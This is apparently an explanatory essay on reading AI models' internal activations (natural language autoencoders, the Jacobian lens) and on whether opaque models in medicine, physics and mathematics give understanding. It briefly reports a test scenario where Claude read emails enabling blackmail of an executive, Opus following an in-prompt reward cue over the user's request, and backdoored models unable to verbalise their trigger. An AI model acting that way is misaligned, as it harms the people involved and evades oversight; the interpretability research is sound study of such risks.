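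#### Changing a rhyme by editing the description

If a description captures something the model uses, editing the description should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits.

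Throughout the description, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. In one example, the second line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The edit succeeded roughly half the time. When it was applied strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but fewer than 80% of the lines ended in either word. Some lines were garbled, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activations entirely with ones rebuilt from the edited description, the rhyme did not change. The same replacement worked on the smaller Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. It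 may have failed on Opus because the tool read the wrong layer, the plan was spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction lost part of the plan.

The success may also have come about because a description full of the word "mouse" simply makes the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. A second experiment is less open to this explanation. A note in the prompt told Opus that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus usually gave an even one. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, Opus gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit named no particular number. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the publicly available version of the model.

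#### Invented details

The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description claimed that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text did not mention. In the poetry example, descriptions quoted earlier lines of verse that did not exist.

To measure how often the descriptions were wrong, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract every checkable claim from a set of them and compare it with the original text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. Most false claims were still related to the text. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. These differences held on average but are too noisy to identify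 a particular false claim. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, while the share of variance recovered rose.

All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can look up. But people mainly want the tool for claims about what the model is thinking, which can't be checked this way. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it may infer more than the activations contain. It also learned from summaries written to sound like a model's thoughts, so it may write what people expect to read.

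For this reason the researchers treat a description as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka, which might have explained the Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. The descriptions could be useful here without being accurate in every detail, because the researchers could confirm the idea in the data.

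Agents given this tool were also better at finding the cause of the chocolate recipes, even without access to any training data. Some descriptions attributed the recipes to known biases in the scoring model. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the specially trained model, so its own weights contained information about those biases. The result shows that the tool can reveal hidden information, but it is harder to tell how much of it came from the activations.

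### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues avoid training a second model to do the describing. They calculate how the activations at some layer affect the words the model may go on to produce. Suppose someone nudges the activations *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* in a text. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final activations, both at that position and at later positions *t*′. A table of all these effects, one for each pair of numbers, is called a Jacobian. The researchers average it over positions and over a thousand pieces of text:

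*J*ℓ = average of (∂*h*_final,*t*′ ÷ ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

To read a particular list of activations, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's usual last step, which turns final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ℓ · *h*ℓ))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, *W* is the model's own table for converting activations into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The output is a ranked list of tokens.

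Averaging across texts separates what an activation stands for from what the model happens to do with it in one text. Suppose nudging an activation in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.5 in each of four texts. In one of them, a question about legs, it also raises the score for "eight" by 0.8, but not in the other three. "Eight" gains more than "spider" in the question about legs, but across all four texts "spider" gains 0.5 on average and "eight" only 0.2, so the lens associates the direction with "spider".

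Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens ranked "spider" highly in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 similar questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

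#### A small share with a large effect

The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a small number of these token directions, usually at most 25, can express. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, after they subtracted what the same number of random directions would explain.

The part of a concept's activations that lies inside the J-space typically accounts for only 6–7% of their variance, but it affects the model's answers much more than the rest does. The researchers recorded the activations for concepts such as "rugby" and separated the two parts. They then asked the model to think of a sport and name it, and tried to replace its choice with another sport. The new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the J-space part, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest. Variance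 is therefore a poor guide to importance, including for the 60–80% that the natural language autoencoders recover.

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest token directions at every position across a range of middle layers, but kept those for any token the model was about to write. Even with the heaviest version of this removal, Sonnet 4.5 remained fluent and did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, judging whether a text was positive or negative, finding answers in a passage and spotting the odd one out.

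But it almost entirely lost the ability to answer questions like the one about the spider, which require an unstated intermediate step. It did much worse than the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. School mathematics suffered much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

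#### What "verbalisable" leaves out

The J-space contains what the model is ready to output, which is different from what people can describe. At least 90% of the model's activity lies outside the J-space, but people may still be able to describe some of it.

For example, a model that continues a text with lines of equal width has to track the number of characters in each line. The lens showed no numbers while the model did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines. The count that controls the line breaks is outside the J-space, but people can easily describe it.

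Much of what lies outside the J-space can probably be put into words too. At most about 15% of a sparse autoencoder's features lay in the J-space, once the researchers had excluded those that merely trigger the next word. The features least connected to it were mostly for bookkeeping, such as the page-range feature and one for the loop variable in a countdown. The lens returned unrelated tokens for these features, but the autoencoder's labels described them well.

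*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects replies from outside researchers whom Anthropic invited to comment on the work. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of consciousness behind many of the experiments, call the discovery a landmark. They also point out that 25 active tokens need not mean 25 ideas, since several may describe aspects of the same thing. In a later experiment that supports their point, the model read a list of unrelated words, and only about six of them were in the lens at any time, with only one or two in any single layer. Much of the commentary addresses whether such a model could be conscious, which is a separate question from whether people can read it.

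Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, reports in the same collection that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. The replication is valuable because he works for a competitor and used a different company's model. He is convinced that models have some internal space for intermediate results and that the lens gives access to part of it. He is less sure about the finer details, some of which may not hold for other models, and he expects the lens to produce many false positives when people use it to investigate model behaviour.

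### Concepts without a word

The lens can return only single tokens, so it has trouble even with familiar concepts whose names are longer than that. "Blackmail", for example, is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary. In a test where the model read emails that would let it blackmail an executive, the lens showed "black", along with "leverage", "compromise" and "scandal". People can work out what these words have in common because they already know the word "blackmail".

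Gurnee and colleagues tried two remedies. They built the first, the template lens, by choosing about 12,700 common words, having Claude write passages that each word would naturally complete, and averaging the model's activations at the end of those passages. This lens did show "blackmail", and also "photosynthesis" where the original lens had shown only "phot". For the second, the oracle lens, they trained a model to propose short phrases whose combined directions come close to the activations. While Haiku 4.5 was reading a piece of code, one of the phrases was "delete keys while iterating", which was the bug in it.

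Longer entries solve the problem for concepts that people can already name or describe briefly. For other concepts, a lens may return something close but misleading. If the toy chess network's third number stands for the long condition imagined earlier, about pawns, a bishop, queens and a rook, the lens might return "endgame" or "bishop". Someone who relied on that label would expect the number to be high in many positions where it is low.

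A natural language autoencoder could write out the whole condition in its 500 tokens, but its training rewards only text that helps the reconstructor. If the verbaliser always wrote "a quiet endgame with bishops" for this condition, the reconstructor could learn which activations to produce for that phrase. The phrase would then have a special meaning for the two models, much as "lack" came to shorten Gemma's answers in the work on new words. Paraphrasing wouldn't expose this special meaning, because "a calm ending in which both sides have bishops" would probably lead to the same reconstruction.

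Nanda's early results may include a real case of a token with such a special use. He found that Chinese characters meaning roughly "what does this mean" became active when Qwen processed ambiguous sentences, and that they seemed to affect how the model handled those sentences. The model presumably wasn't about to output that question, so the characters may stand for some step in resolving an ambiguity that users have no everyday term for.

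Sometimes the lens shows nothing relevant, even for a concept with a simple name. When Sonnet 4.5 read sentences in the past tense, a linear probe for tense responded strongly, even after Gurnee and colleagues had removed the probe's J-space component, but "past" remained far down the lens's ranking. Swapping number words also failed in all 48 trials at normal strength, whereas swapping countries worked in 42 of 48. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the number words. Natural language autoencoders may have similar gaps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a secret trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to put the trigger into words, even though other tools can detect it.

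### What the unexplained part might be

The percentages for the tools can't be used to rank them. The J-space's 10% counts only what goes beyond random directions. The oracle lens explained 31% of the variance on average, measured after the researchers had rescaled the activations so that directions with little variation counted as much as those with a lot. The percentages also come from different models and layers. None of them measures how many concepts a tool has missed, because one concept can take up a large or a tiny share of the variance.

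What a tool misses could be noise, an error by the tool, or a concept that it failed to express. A language model produces almost the same activations each time it reads the same text, so noise here means variation that the model doesn't use. The toy autoencoder's missing 0.04 is a tool error. When Gurnee and colleagues find lens readings they can't interpret, they can't tell whether the averaging caused the problem, the concept has no single-token name, or they are failing to recognise something real. They haven't systematically studied how often each happens.

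An experiment could replace a model's activations with a tool's reconstruction, which removes everything the tool missed. If this changes the model's answers no more than adding a random error of the same size, the missing part is probably noise. But the result can depend heavily on which tasks are tested. Removing the J-space had only a small effect on most predictions in ordinary text but almost wiped out two-step reasoning, so researchers who tested only ordinary text might have dismissed it as noise.

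If the missing part does matter, researchers could test whether it is a real concept or a tool error by retraining the tool with a larger catalogue, more data and a different random start. Tool error should shrink or change between attempts, while a real concept should keep appearing in the same place. Engels and colleagues found that larger autoencoders fail on the same passages, which suggests a lasting cause. This is not conclusive, because all sparse autoencoders are trained to represent activations as sums of a few directions and may therefore miss the same things. A direction that both a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder miss would be a stronger candidate for a real concept.

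People could then study the passages in which this direction is strongest, describe what they have in common, and use the description to predict the direction's strength in new passages. If the predictions are accurate, the concept can be described and the tools had failed to describe it. If descriptions fail but people who have studied the examples can still sort new passages correctly, people can learn the concept but not put it into words. Grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's ideas in this way. If neither works, the concept might be beyond people, or the direction might not represent a single concept.

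Another test is for a person to rewrite a description by hand and see whether the reconstructor's output improves. If it does, the verbaliser was the weak point and English was adequate. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the reconstructor has learned to use only the kind of text the verbaliser produces.

Researchers could also test what happens when the template lens has no word for a concept. They choose the lens's vocabulary themselves, so they could delete "blackmail" and run the same emails through it again. If "threat" or "scandal" took its place with a high score, a person reading the list would have no sign that anything was missing. If every remaining word scored poorly, low scores throughout a list could help researchers find concepts for which no word exists.

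## Whether a model nobody can read gives insight

People may still learn something from a model even when they can't describe everything it represents. Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, are a good test case because eye doctors can't tell a patient's sex from them. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained networks on photographs from about 284,000 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, including sex. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the networks correctly identified which was which about 97% of the time.

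### Four things people call insight

The retinal network makes correct predictions, which some people would already call insight. Its success also shows that the photographs contain some pattern that differs between men and women. An explanation would identify what differs and why. People may also become able to use the pattern in new cases, for instance by spotting it without the network or by working out whether it would persist in a diseased eye.

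Prediction and explanation do not always go together. Sailors predicted tides from tables long before Newton explained them, and geologists can explain earthquakes but cannot predict when the next one will happen.

Poplin and colleagues also mapped the areas that most influenced the network's predictions. For sex, these were mainly the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels and the macula at the centre of vision. Doctors could see from the maps which areas the network used, but not which features in them mattered.

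Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) went further in *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method*. They trained their own network to predict sex, studied maps of this kind, and wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female retinas differ. They tested all 14 on new photographs, and nine held up. Five of those nine held up again on another new set. In men, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

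Testing twice was sensible because, even if all 14 guesses had been false, an average of 0.7 of them would have passed a single round at the usual 5% significance level.

The researchers then taught the signs to 26 eye doctors. Before the training, the doctors did no better than chance or than a group of non-experts. Afterwards they did significantly better. Like the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, the doctors had learned from a machine, but they could also describe what they had learned.

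This still doesn't explain why men have longer retinal vessels, or show that the network relies on these five signs. People who compare two groups of photographs may find real differences that the network ignores. Researchers could check by darkening the area around the optic disc in women's photographs and seeing whether the network's output shifts towards "man".

### Opacity or weak evidence?

Philosophers disagree about whether people need to understand a model before they can use it to understand the world. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that they mostly don't. In her view, the obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it models.

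She starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which is simple enough to run with coins on a board. Schelling used two kinds of coin and moved any coin that had fewer than 30% of its own kind among its neighbours. After enough moves the board was segregated, although no coin needed a majority of its own kind nearby. The model shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences. It doesn't show that any real city became segregated this way, and inspecting the program or following each coin would not help establish that. Researchers had to study where real people want to live, which they did years later.

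Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that the look of a mole is related to cancer, so she thinks the network can help them understand why a mole needs a biopsy.
- Deep Patient, trained on the records of some 700,000 patients, predicts 78 medical conditions. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because routine check-ups include a test for diabetes, so being tested says little about who has it. The model may therefore partly track doctors' decisions to order tests, and the link to the diseases themselves is weaker.
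- One predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites, and told gay from straight men in 91% of pairs. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also picks up grooming and the way people pose, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

Since the opacity is the same and the understanding differs, Sullivan concludes that the evidence makes the difference.

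Her critics answer that the comparison supports only half of this conclusion. Three plants in equally poor soil will grow to different heights if they get different amounts of water, but the poor soil may still be stunting all three.

They also dispute her claim that a network's hidden workings are as harmless as those of an ordinary subroutine. A climate scientist can use a program that computes factorials without knowing how it works, because she knows what a factorial is. But nobody can give a similar definition of the function an image classifier computes, and there are too many possible pictures to list its answer for each.

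Critics mainly argue that a model can predict well for the wrong reasons, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. If people don't know which features a model uses, they can't tell whether those features explain anything. Sullivan could rightly reply that the asthma rule was a case of a bad link between model and world, which she warns about. But doctors found the bad link by reading the model, so evidence about the link is hard to separate from knowledge of the model.

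The two sides disagree less in later work. Sullivan writes that a model's inner details matter less than the higher-level features on which it bases its decisions. This is a large concession, because people often can't read those features in a network that works from pixels. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022), she also argues that people should demand more transparency where mistakes would do more harm.

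Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, proposes treating machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe how something behaves but not why. Tide tables are a simple example. I expect most opaque models to be more like tide tables than like Schelling's board, where people at least know the rule the coins follow.

### Ideas from a model, proof from elsewhere

An opaque model can also contribute to knowledge even if nobody trusts it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) relies on an old distinction between how scientists arrive at an idea and how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said that a daydream about a snake biting its tail gave him the ring structure of benzene. Chemists accepted the ring because of experiments and didn't need to examine the daydream.

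A result about knots fits this account well. In *Advancing Mathematics by Guiding Human Intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from measurements of its geometry. The network did far better than chance, which suggested an unknown connection between the two, and its predictions depended mostly on three of the measurements. Mathematicians guessed a formula from this, found counterexamples, then corrected the formula and proved it without relying on the network.

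This works only where people have another practical way to check the idea. If Deep Patient predicts that someone will probably develop schizophrenia, their doctor may have to wait years to find out whether the prediction is right, and has to decide what to do in the meantime.

*On Scientific Understanding with Artificial Intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) lists inspiration of this kind as one of three roles for AI in science. The other two are an instrument that reveals what people couldn't otherwise observe, like a microscope, and an agent that itself understands.

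For the last role, Krenn and colleagues borrow a criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a theory if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the full calculation. For example, someone who understands gases knows that a sealed can may burst in a fire. They require an AI system to do this in new situations and to pass its understanding on to a person. In their test, a referee questions a student and the student's teacher, who may be a human or a machine. In 2022 they knew of no system that met these requirements.

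The requirement that a machine be able to teach what it understands is debatable, since a brilliant scientist who explains things badly still understands them. But the requirement ensures that people benefit from the machine's understanding.

### Turning a network into a formula

Symbolic regression is a more direct way to get something readable out of a network. A program tries many formulas to find a short one whose outputs nearly match the network's.

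Suppose a network has learned the force between two bodies, and gives 12.1 at distance 1, 2.9 at distance 2 and 0.8 at distance 4. The program minimises

average error + 0.05 × (number of symbols in the formula).

| Formula for distance *r* | Average error | Symbols | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ÷ *r* | 1.80 | 3 | 1.95 |
| 12 ÷ *r*² | 0.08 | 5 | 0.33 |
| *a* + *b* ÷ *r* + *c* ÷ *r*², with the best *a*, *b* and *c* | 0 | 11 | 0.55 |

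The longest formula fits perfectly only because it copies the network's small errors. The program picks 12 ÷ *r*² instead. A person can use this formula to calculate that the force at distance 10 should be 0.12, whereas the network was not trained on that distance and its answer might be far off.

In *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of real data on the movements of the Sun, the planets and the large moons, then searched for a formula for the forces it had learned. They got Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. The method also inferred the masses, which they had not supplied.

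However, they had also built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the network, along with the assumption that the force law is the same in every place and direction. The network calculated a separate force for each pair of bodies, and a formula could describe that force. Without this part, the program might have had nothing simple to find. Like the network that adds by rotating, this one had learned something for which people already had the mathematics.

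The formula gives people three of the four kinds of insight: they can use it to make predictions, describe the pattern, and work out new cases. It doesn't explain why gravity weakens with the square of the distance, but Newton didn't explain this either and chose not to propose a cause.

### Sharper pictures of a black hole

Astronomers face the same questions without knowing the answer in advance. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to photograph black holes. Its few telescopes record only part of the information in an image, so very different pictures fit the data, and a program has to use assumptions to fill the gaps, such as that the picture is fairly smooth. The team published its first image, of the black hole M87*, two years after taking the data, and its 2025 image used data from 2021, a backlog that machine learning could clear.

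*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) argues that astronomers can trust such methods without examining their inner workings if the training data cover a wide range of physical possibilities and researchers keep track of biases and test the method where other methods have already given answers. Where no such answers exist, the results must agree with those of independent methods.

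One cosmology model estimated the density of matter in the universe to within about 10% from a single simulated galaxy. But when its makers trained it on galaxies from one set of simulations, it failed on galaxies from another, and they couldn't easily tell why.

A method called PRIMO has produced an image of M87* about twice as sharp as the original. It learned how fine details usually go with coarse ones from 30,720 snapshots of simulated gas around black holes, and uses this to add detail that the telescopes can't resolve. Doboszewski and Elder don't consider the extra detail reliable, because no independent method can check it. PRIMO also takes its estimate of the black hole's mass partly from the earlier analysis of the same data, so agreement between the two images is weaker evidence than it looks. Two independent methods that each produce a false ring one time in ten would both do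 so one time in a hundred, but if one takes its assumptions from the other, the chance could be nearly one in ten.

They worry more about the opacity of the simulations behind PRIMO than about the machine learning. PRIMO is easier to follow than a deep network, but the simulations are not. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the team compared simulations with eleven observed facts, such as its size and how quickly its brightness changes. No simulation matched all eleven. Astronomers can't tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong or the calculations are too coarse. A learning method trained on these simulations would inherit any errors in them.

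Some physicists set a stricter standard than the philosophers Doboszewski and Elder do. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) hold that a genuine discovery must be both interpretable and explainable. They use "interpretable" to mean that people can follow, at least roughly, how the model gets from input to output, and "explainable" to mean that people can connect what it has learned to existing knowledge of the field. They think people need interpretability to check and trust a result, and that a result without explainability is only a list of numbers.

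Doboszewski and Elder, like Duede, apply a looser standard to a model that only speeds up an existing calculation, so they would all allow an opaque program to process routine observations. They disagree about using one to investigate something new. Doboszewski and Elder compare opaque methods to microscopes, which people can trust without knowing how they work, as long as other checks agree. Duede objects that the reasons for trusting an instrument or a human expert don't carry over to deep learning.

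Agreement between independent methods seems enough to establish that a black hole has a ring. Gambhir and colleagues' standard makes more sense for claims about why the ring looks the way it does. The trouble with Sagittarius A* supports applying their standard to those claims, because astronomers who can't trace a failed prediction to an assumption don't know what to change.

### Proofs that a program has checked

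In mathematics, people can be completely certain that a result is true without knowing why. A small program checks each step of a proof written in Lean against fixed rules of logic. If every step passes, the theorem follows, no matter who or what wrote the proof. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, writes its proofs in Lean, so people can be sure of its results even if nobody has followed the reasoning.

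Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because negative numbers aren't natural numbers. A theorem that uses this subtraction may mean something different from what a reader expects.

Understanding a proof takes more than checking that it is correct. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could check by hand. William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the proof was controversial because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem itself.

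People can read every line of a Lean proof, unlike a list of activations, but they may not see the idea behind it, such as why the proof introduces a certain quantity 400 lines before using it. Mathematicians can look for that idea afterwards, and often find a shorter proof along the way, but this takes time. If a program produced 700 proofs and one mathematician needed a week for each, studying them all would take more than 13 years.

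### Believing that one understands

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research*, worry that scientists won't notice what they are missing. They draw on psychological findings that people tend to think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it, and to mistake knowledge that others have, or that they could look up, for their own. Messeri and Crockett expect scientists to do the same with AI tools, and to believe they understand a phenomenon because they have a model that predicts it.

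They describe two related illusions. Scientists may think they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also think a tool is objective when it reflects its data and its makers.

This argument is based on how people behave in other settings, not on measurements of how often scientists who use AI overestimate their understanding. Scientists have also long relied on colleagues and software they couldn't check, though AI may make the problem worse because it gives fluent answers on almost any subject. People who think they have understood a model can check by writing down what they have learned and trying it on new cases, as the eye doctors did.

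### When familiar concepts don't fit together

A model nobody can read might also show people that their own concepts are incomplete. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and tracks the distance to each pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other, but a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both. If the Earth's radius is 1, diving from the equator to a depth of 0.1 reduces the distance to each pole from 1.57 to 1.41, measured along the sphere at the traveller's depth. The traveller's two concepts seem to contradict each other until someone adds a third, depth.

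Parisini and colleagues turn this into a rule about signs. Two known concepts and an unnamed feature are "frustrated" if

sign of (similarity of the two concepts) ≠ sign of (first concept's similarity to the feature × second concept's similarity to the feature).

Suppose two concepts have a similarity of −0.6, and some feature has similarities of −0.7 and −0.5 to them. The product of the feature's two similarities is +0.35, which has the opposite sign to −0.6, so there is a conflict with a strength of 0.35. A feature with similarities of 0.4 and −0.5 gives a product of −0.20, which has the same sign as −0.6, so there is no conflict.

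To find such features, they train a concept bottleneck model on the known concepts and a sparse autoencoder on the same activations, then compare the directions the two models learn. They give more weight to directions that change the output of a small black-box classifier, especially in cases where the classifier is uncertain. In simulations of a flat and a round Earth, this weighted comparison showed more frustration on the round one, while an ordinary comparison showed no clear difference.

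A missing concept of this kind can make a readable model worse. Suppose the answer is "yes" whenever a known concept and a missing one add up to more than zero. The missing concept equals *b* times the known one plus an independent part, and the known concept and the independent part follow the same bell curve around zero. The best guess from the known concept alone is then right with probability

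½ + arctan(1 + *b*) ÷ π.

If *b* is 0.5, the two concepts tend to point the same way and the guess is right 81% of the time. The guess is right 75% of the time if the concepts are unrelated, and 65% of the time if *b* is −0.5 and they partly cancel out. In 600 artificial datasets, Parisini and colleagues found that bottleneck models did worse when the missing concepts conflicted with the known ones than when they reinforced them. Black-box models did about equally well in both cases, so the task had not become harder.

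They also tried two real tasks. For detecting sarcasm in 28,000 headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which oppose each other, and the missing one was the intensity of the sentiment, which goes with both. For telling gulls from terns, the known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing one was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, frustration between the known concepts fell once the bottleneck model had learned the missing concept.

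These results are promising, but the evidence is limited. Both differences barely passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.0488), and they come from ten training runs that share much of their data. The score for a pair of concepts also uses only the feature that conflicts most, so a longer list of features is more likely to contain a strong conflict by chance.

"Contradiction" is too strong a word for what the rule detects. Strong feeling can occur with both praise and complaint even though headlines seldom contain both. This is consistent, and only breaks the expectation that two things that each tend to occur with a third will also occur with each other. Frustration is therefore a reason to look for a missing concept, but it doesn't prove there is one.

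The researchers also knew the missing concept each time, because they had left it out themselves. In a real search, people would have only an unnamed feature and would have to work out what it stands for. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) points out that translating a model's output into scientific concepts can require assumptions about the subject the model is supposed to help people understand. The traveller who believes in a flat Earth might label the feature "ocean", because it is strongest there, and never think of depth.

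A fairer test would hide the missing concept from the people doing the search. One group would get the features with the highest frustration scores, another would get features chosen at random, and both would try to name a concept that improves the readable model. If the first group succeeded more often, the scores would have helped people find a concept they lacked.

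## What can go wrong when decisions rest on unreadable concepts

A hospital that acts on a faulty model can harm patients, while researchers who fail to find a missing concept lose some time. The hospital can check the model's answers against the correct ones without understanding how the model works. Reading the model is so much extra work that is worth doing only if it reveals faults that tests miss, or reveals faults earlier or with less effort than tests do, as it did with the pneumonia model's asthma rule.

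### Race in medical images

Radiologists have generally believed that they can't tell a patient's race from an x-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks that can predict from x-rays whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. On chest x-rays, their AUC for Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The networks did about as well on chest x-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of their training data. On mammograms the AUC was 0.81.

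The researchers then checked whether familiar facts about the patients could explain this. If the networks recognised race from body size, for example, body size alone should predict race well.

| Used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest x-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build combined | 0.64–0.65 |

They also capped the brightness of the x-rays so that dense bone no longer stood out. This hardly changed the result, though they acknowledge that some trace of bone may have remained. In most cases the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. When the images were filtered to leave only fine detail, the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that they were x-rays, but the networks still did well. However, a network trained on data in which every group had the same mix of diseases reached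 only 0.75, perhaps because disease plays some part or because balancing the data left fewer images.

These tests show that no single familiar fact is enough, but many weak clues together could be. About 40 independent clues, each with an AUC of 0.6, would together reach 0.95 if each followed a bell curve. That would also explain why no part of the image seemed to matter much.

Later research has found some of the clues. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether AI can identify race from a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey, with no information about where the pixels are. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), it can. Gichoya and colleagues had been unable to identify race from average brightness, but the two results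 are compatible because images with very different counts can have the same average. For example, an image that is half black and half white has the same average brightness as one that is uniformly mid-grey.

The way staff take the x-ray is another weak clue to a patient's race. In data from *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), the beam passed through the body from front to back in 76% of White patients' x-rays and 69% of Black patients'. Predicting race from the beam's direction alone would give an AUC of about 0.54. The same study generated x-rays in which the signs a network used became gradually stronger, and asked experts to describe the change. As the score for "Black" rose, the bones stood out more, the collarbones sat lower relative to the top of the lungs, and the upper lungs looked smaller. The experts warned that social and behavioural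 differences between the groups might explain such signs.

Other studies also suggest that networks do not predict race mainly from anatomy. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of x-rays in words, attributes most of the networks' success to non-biological causes, such as how staff took the images. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex at new hospitals, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. For heart MRI, the maps in *An investigation into the causes of race bias* highlighted areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin. People can now name several signs of race in medical images, but nobody has shown that these fully explain the networks' accuracy on chest x-rays.

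#### Whether it affects diagnosis

A network that can learn to recognise race does not necessarily use race to diagnose disease, and Gichoya and colleagues did not test whether diagnostic models do. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already reported that models more often declared ill patients healthy if they were Black, Hispanic, female, young or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. This error is dangerous because the patient may get no treatment.

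In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for a connection between the two findings. They trained thousands of models to detect disease, then measured how well a new final layer could predict a patient's race, sex or age from each model's activations. Models whose activations revealed more about these groups also tended to have larger gaps between the groups in how often they missed disease. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between how well race could be predicted and the size of the racial gap was 0.71. This strengthens the concern that the models used race but doesn't prove it, since something else could increase both the racial information in the activations and the gap.

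Special training methods closed these gaps on data from the hospital that supplied the training images, but didn't reliably do so elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient group, models with smaller gaps at the first hospital tended to have larger gaps at others. In 3 more, gaps at the first hospital were only weakly related to gaps at others.

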